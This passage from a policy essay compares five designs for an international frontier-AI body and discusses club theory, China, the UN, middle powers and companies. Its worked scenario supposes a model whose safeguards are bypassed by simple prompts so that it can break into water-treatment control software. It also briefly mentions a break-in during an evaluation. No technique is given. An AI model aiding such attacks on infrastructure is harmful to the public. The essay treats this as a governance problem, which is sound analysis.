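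Altman's colleague Chris Lehane hoped for more dependable access to models. Such access could serve as a reward, and might persuade a government to pay for a testing institute it would otherwise put off. But only the United States could promise access to American models, so the body would have to persuade Washington to act on its grades.

The founders would need a leaders' statement and a charter, then a host agreement once the staff outgrew borrowed offices. The body could later become an association under national law, as the FSB did.

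The objection to this design is that it could be too slow. A standard that took two years to negotiate might describe tests for models no longer in use. Members could reduce the delay by adopting tests through a silence procedure. A test that a technical committee proposed in March could then take effect by May unless a member objected.

### A US-led coalition tied to model access

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both proposed a US-led coalition at Évian, and Amodei wanted it to cover model access and a chip trade that excluded China. Such a coalition would be a club, a group whose members share a benefit they can deny to outsiders. That benefit could make the burdens of membership worth accepting. For example, a country that wanted a model to protect its power grid would have a strong reason to guard the model properly and to stop its own firms from reselling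 chips.

Lehane said other leaders at the lunch accepted that the United States "certainly could play the lead role" on standards, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. No public account shows that they also agreed to American control over who may use a model, which is much harder to accept than American leadership of a discussion.

The coalition could begin with a leaders' statement and memoranda between the US Commerce Department and its counterparts. These should set out security rules, who chooses the users in each country and how much notice a partner gets before losing access. The United States could then write an exception for partners into its export regulations. It could still repeal the exception, but that would take more work than sending a letter to one company.

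Allies have good reason to doubt such promises. In July 2026, Oxford researchers told British MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The next day, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A coalition built on access could make this dependence worse, because members might stop funding alternatives.

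The best reply is that the United States depends on its allies too. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an article from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank that works on relations with Europe, argued that export controls on frontier AI will not work without them. If the coalition made decisions about chips and models together, allies could ask for secure access in return for enforcing the controls.

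GMF's article also explains why the countries involved might not want to use the existing export control groups. Those groups have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly to keep up with AI. A smaller coalition of countries that control the important supplies could agree more quickly on access, safety requirements and export rules.

As a possible first step, the article proposed a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, mainly to settle disputes about AI export controls before they damaged the relationship. The group would be attached to a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the European Union have already committed to pursue, under which each would accept certain security checks made by the other. It would also draw on cooperation in Pax Silica and the Trusted Tech Alliance.

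In June, such a group would have given European officials a place to ask about the order that cut off Anthropic's models. It would have prevented the cut-off only if Washington had promised to consult before acting. The group would depend on a security agreement that is unfinished. Britain, Canada and Japan would need a separate arrangement or an invitation.

Other governments might prefer to rely less on American models. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from a network of think tanks that advises the G7, proposed a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. Countries that could not afford to compete at the frontier alone would gain experience and trust by running it, and might later fund and govern research together. The network wanted high transparency standards so that outsiders could check the work. The cluster would take years to produce an alternative to the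 leading models, but it could give researchers in smaller countries somewhere to study open models much sooner.

### One dangerous model under all five designs

Suppose an American company releases a model that people use in fifteen countries: the G7 members, Australia, Brazil, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and South Korea. The model runs only on the company's servers. One Monday, the company's engineers discover that a simple series of prompts gets around the model's safeguards and lets the model break into the software that controls water treatment plants. They tell the US government that afternoon.

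On day one, under the G7 design, an American official would call the other members and the EU, which would inform the Netherlands. The other seven countries would hear nothing through the group. An OECD unit with GPAI's membership would cover every country except Kenya, but it would have to decide what it could safely tell more than 40 governments about an unfixed flaw.

A summit secretariat using the Oxford list would include China but leave out Brazil, Kenya and Norway. In an AI emergency, the United States would probably refuse to send it the details, so the staff could do little more than pass on a general warning. A finance-style body would depend on its members' laws. If each member had an office for AI incidents, the American office could alert the others directly, but the body's headquarters would have no part in the emergency.

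The US-led coalition might spread a warning fastest, because the US government would both receive the report and run the group. It could warn every partner at once through the officials who managed each partner's access. Countries outside the coalition would depend on a partner to tell them.

In week one, governments would need to know how easy the attack was and whether a new filter could stop it. In all five designs, national institutes would do the testing, beginning with the American one. British testers might join quickly because they already work with leading developers. Italy and Germany, which take part in the testing network only through the EU, would probably wait for others' results.

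The OECD unit could give all the testers the same reporting form and combine their findings. The finance-style body would be most useful at this stage if its members had already agreed on a method, because two institutes would then be less likely to spend the week arguing about different scores. None of the designs would give a foreign institute the right to examine the model without its safeguards. The company would have to agree, and after the events of June the company might also need an American licence.

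In the first month, somebody would have to decide whether to keep the model switched off, limit it to people who defend computer systems, or restore it with a new filter. In June 2026, the American government and Anthropic settled a similar question in 19 days without a formal decision by any ally, and the same would probably happen here. Other governments could restrict the model in their own countries, but they could not make the company turn it back on.

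A G7 group could try to agree on a joint position, though a single member could block it. The OECD unit could publish lessons after the company had fixed the flaw. The summit secretariat could put the case on the agenda of a meeting that might be a year away. The finance-style body could later review whether the United States had followed the agreed rules. Partners in the US-led coalition might have a right to be consulted, if their memoranda included one, but Washington would still make the decision.

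| Design | Told on day one | Tests in week one | Decides on access in month one | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 working group | G7 members and the EU | American institute, then others the company admits | US government and company, after G7 talks | No joint position without consensus; seven user countries left out |
| OECD unit | Contact points in 14 of the 15 countries, with few details | National institutes; the unit combines results | US government and company | Too many governments for secret details |
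| Summit secretariat | Core group, with a general warning | National institutes | US government and company | Sensitive details cannot go to a group that includes China; next summit may be far off |
| Finance-style body | National incident offices, if members have created them | National institutes, using an agreed method | US government and company; a review follows | Depends on American law; the review comes too late |
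| US-led coalition | Partners | American institute, then approved partners | US government, perhaps after consulting partners | Allies cannot overrule Washington; outsiders left out |

If the company had released the model's weights, anyone could test the model, but no government could withdraw the copies. The decision in the first month would instead be about protecting water plants.

The designs could also work together if they all used one definition of an incident. The G7 group could send the first warning, the OECD could keep the reporting form and record the follow-up, and a standards body could prepare the tests in advance. The largest gap in each of the five designs is the lack of an American promise to warn allies on the first day and consult them before cutting off their access. A secretariat cannot fill that gap, but Washington could make the promise in a memorandum before anyone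 had chosen a host.

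## Who would belong: the United States, China, middle powers and companies

The United States has little reason to promise to warn and consult its allies. It already has the best models, so it would gain less from an international body on frontier AI than its allies would.

### What holds a club together

The economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs deals with goods that members can share and outsiders can be kept from using, such as a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so a club has a best size. With frontier AI, the main equivalent of crowding is the risk of leaks, since every extra government that learns about an unfixed flaw might leak it.

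In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus used the same idea to explain why climate agreements fail. Countries free-ride, benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, "there were no penalties for dropping out", he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014). In his model, groups without penalties for outsiders held together only if they asked for very small cuts, but small trade penalties on outsiders could hold a large group together.

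Generally, a country stays and complies as long as the benefit it would lose by leaving is greater than the burden of the rules. Suppose five countries form a club for access to restricted AI models, and country A supplies all the models. The numbers below are invented and stand for value per year.

| | Country A | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost by leaving | 3 (allies' test results and warnings) | 10 (access to A's models) |
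| Cost of the rules | 5 (giving notice and consulting) | 4 (security and testing) |
| Net gain from staying | −2 | 6 |

The other four stay, and would stay even if A added conditions that raised their costs from 4 to 9. But A does better by leaving, because it keeps its own models either way.

The club also has to catch members that break the rules. If breaking them carries a probability p of losing access, a member will comply only while p × 10 is greater than 4, so p has to be above 40 per cent. The club therefore needs reviews to detect violations, but these would do little to discipline A, because nobody can cut A off from its own models.

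The other four could change A's decision by supplying something it needs. If they sell A chip equipment worth 4 a year to it, and would stop if it left, A would lose 7 by leaving and save only 5, so it would stay in an ordinary year. In an emergency, however, A might lose 9 instead of 5 by waiting to consult allies, and it would then break its promise when the others were relying on it.

A climate club is easier to hold together than an AI club in one respect, because many countries can impose the trade penalty and no single country supplies the whole benefit. An AI club can deny a rule-breaker access to a model, but it has to be careful about withholding warnings of dangerous models, because an attack could then spread to everyone else.

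### Can the body work if Washington may withdraw?

The case for American leadership is mainly practical. The US government can order most of the leading developers to report an accident or hold back a release, and only it can offer foreign governments access to unreleased models. Without the United States, an international body might have only older models to test, even if its testers were excellent.

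The US government has also limited its own powers before, when distrust threatened American business. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the June 2026 shutdown to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the leaks occurred and pressed the White House to consider the damage to American companies. The Obama administration declassified a large amount of information, appointed independent experts to review its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners in 2014. But the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

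The obvious objection is that an American president can withdraw access before a committee can meet. Chatham House described relying on one superpower as a bet that that country will stay willing and able to provide access for many years. It advised countries that make this bet to get the terms in writing, including when access can be suspended, and to keep enough expertise at home to change course.

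Others would prefer a body that could run without the United States. At a meeting in Ottawa on the International AI Safety Report, some experts and officials feared that Washington was not a "good-faith actor" on safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. They wanted a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada. Such a body could test any model on sale in its member countries, study open models and share incident reports, and it could continue whatever the result of an American election.

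A body without the United States would know little about the newest American models, and equivalents would be very hard to build. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Kerry's count of 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects and reports that a group of British companies plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But in Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, the Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman pointed out that the leading American companies have far more money and computing power than their foreign competitors, and he saw little prospect of Europe or Japan catching up.

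The third option is to make the United States depend on its partners too, through the parts of the chip industry that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control. An essay from the research group Forethought describes a "chips for frontier access" bargain, in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying AI. In an interview with Reed, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht said he would rather combine the whole alliance's supply chain, with each country doing what it does best.

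The Forethought essay also raises the main difficulty, which is that the United States might become so powerful that it no longer needed the bargain. As a late-stage remedy, the essay suggests that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. No American government is likely to agree to that, and a threat to attack an ally's territory could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

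Withholding chip equipment is a more realistic threat, but it would work slowly because the factories already have machines, while the Dutch and Japanese firms would lose sales immediately. Washington could also retaliate, since American companies supply parts and software that the chip industry needs. The four countries would have to act together, even though all of them rely on American military protection.

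So this kind of leverage is better for negotiating terms than for punishing a breach during a crisis. For example, when Washington next wants the Netherlands to tighten controls on ASML's machines, the Dutch could ask in return for notice before any cut-off of access to models. Allies could also protect themselves by keeping the body's staff, money and records outside the United States. If Washington left, the allies would lose that access but still have a working body for it to rejoin.

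### Should China be inside?

Supporters of an allies-first body can point to the G20. China's membership there already rules out joint work on chip controls and restricted models, and makes it unsafe to share flaws that have not been fixed. In a permanent body that worked by consensus, China could also block decisions. A small allied group could agree on tests and definitions first and invite China to discuss them later.

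Neither the United States nor China can yet check whether the other is keeping a serious promise. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI called a treaty between them a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expected an AI disaster with a large death toll to push Trump and Xi into a deal anyway, but said the technology to verify that China had stopped did not exist.

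The opposing argument is that an allied body would leave out many of the models that could cause an accident. GMF cited reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does. America's partners also use Chinese models. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. If Singapore found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, an allied body could warn its members, but it would have no agreed way to reach the Chinese engineers who could fix it.

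The United States and China can also cooperate without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argued for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Governments would agree in advance on what evidence should make them slow down, so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. The aim makes sense, but Harris's objection still applies, because a brake is enforceable only if somebody can tell whether the other side has used it.

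In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul wants to keep China from acquiring technology that threatens American security, but thinks some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers is better than two separate blocs. A standing body that followed this approach would exclude China from decisions on chips and access but include it in talks on accidents and loss of control. Leaders' meetings alone are unlikely to achieve much. Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they agreed on nothing significant.

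### China's organisation and the UN

China has its own plan for a wider body. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government wanted to base in Shanghai. The plan appeals to countries that want computing power, training and a say in the rules but have received little of these from the G7.

Its drawback is that the country supplying most of the benefits would also be the hardest to discipline, which is also what worries America's allies about a US-led coalition. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warned that China might offer AI infrastructure to countries that had failed to secure their own, in return for long-term dependence. He compared this to China's financing of roads and ports abroad. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker argued that competing American, Chinese and UN models push countries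 with few resources to pick a side, and that these countries would do better to work together regionally.

The UN is the most inclusive alternative. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. By September 2026 the panel had published its first thematic brief, and Secretary-General António Guterres had invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute, Elbalad News reported. A government that distrusts a finding from a British institute may accept it from the UN.

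But UN talks can be very slow. UN members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and an attempt to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered another setback, according to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. His guest, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, discussed how differently rich and poor countries see the dangers of AI. The UN is better suited to publishing science and hearing from countries that allied groups leave out than to responding to emergencies.

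### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are countries with some influence on world events but much less than the United States or China. There is no agreed list, but Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* suggested that perhaps ten or 15 members of the G20 qualify. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers in January 2026 to act together, but nine months later the newspaper called the response "distinctly patchy". Brazil, India and South Africa were unsure that Canada had a mandate to lead them.

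On AI they have at least signed something. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint call on 21 September 2026, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should have their models tested before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
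- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models cross certain thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had signed, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). PYMNTS said they supported creating an international agency, but they had only asked UN members to explore the idea.

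The first signatories of the call for global oversight of frontier AI models included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. But five of the six governments that appear on both official lists for the Paris Call in November had already signed this one, so it may have helped to form a group.

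Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, thought the leaders had chosen the wrong goal. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

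In a Project Syndicate article summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed something between a declaration and a treaty. Middle powers would open their combined markets only to AI models whose developers met common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on red lines for developers before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

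A company might submit a new model to an approved institute in Seoul or Paris, and every participating country would accept the result. If the model failed, the company would have to fix it or give up sales in all those countries. This would give middle powers a penalty of the kind Nordhaus recommended, which they could use without Washington's permission. The EU already has some of the legal powers this would require. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts to help.

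In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that middle powers have this kind of leverage. He accepts that a law like the AI Act formally sets conditions only for entering a market. But companies cannot easily build a separate product for each market, so the rules also affect how they develop models in the United States. The American government could see that as foreign interference and retaliate. A company could also keep its newest model out of the group's markets, which would hurt the hospitals and businesses there that wanted to use it.

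Some members of the group could free-ride on others. If India and Japan refused a model and Brazil admitted it, Brazilian firms would gain an advantage over Indian and Japanese ones. Testing models before sale also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. To cover such cases, governments would have to set conditions for the developer as well as the model. They could require any company that sells to them to report serious accidents during its internal tests, wherever they happen.

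Leicht would rather have safety advocates in middle powers work on making AI use go well at home. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly recommends practical uses in areas such as farming, shipbuilding and health care, with safety built in from the start. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that these countries pool their resources for AI in transport, telecommunications and other regulated industries, where reliability and control matter more than price. This advice is sensible for jobs and growth, but a country that followed only these recommendations would still depend on others to find out whether a model was dangerous.

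Making market access depend on compliance is therefore worth trying, provided the first requirements are easy to meet. A developer is unlikely to leave the EU, Indian and Japanese markets to avoid filing an incident report, but it might well leave them, at least for a while, to avoid handing over an unreleased model without its safeguards.

### What place companies should have

Developers have the training records, the logs of what their agents did and the engineers who can explain both, so they know things about their models that no government can easily find out alone. A body that excluded them would learn about accidents late and might set tests that do not work. Some of the largest developers also say they want international oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

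Companies also have selfish reasons to take part. RUSI argued that, without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the American government alone and is easier to pressure. If several governments had published rules on who may see a model before release, a company could cite those rules when officials asked for more. Allies would benefit too, because Washington now uses a classified threshold to decide which models it previews, and they cannot see it.

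The argument against giving companies a vote is that they would be setting their own rules, as they already do with their Seoul thresholds. A large developer could also support tests that its smaller competitors cannot afford. RUSI noted that a company that gives the US government early access can gain contracts and an advantage over its rivals. Such a company might be slow to support any rule that Washington disliked.

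The FATF relies on banks for information, but governments make the decisions in its plenary. An AI body could likewise ask developers to comment on draft tests and call in their engineers during an emergency, while leaving governments to vote on thresholds, membership and findings. It would also need to hear from smaller firms, developers of open models, and outside researchers, who can say when a large company's technical objection is really a commercial one.

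Governments would have to accept limits in return. According to RUSI, developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is also their regulator, and anything it learns could lead to a fine. A separate institute could do the testing instead and pass on only serious dangers. RUSI also suggested following ordinary computer security rules, which give testers only the access they need, for a limited time. Companies would have less excuse to refuse if they knew who would see their models and for how long.
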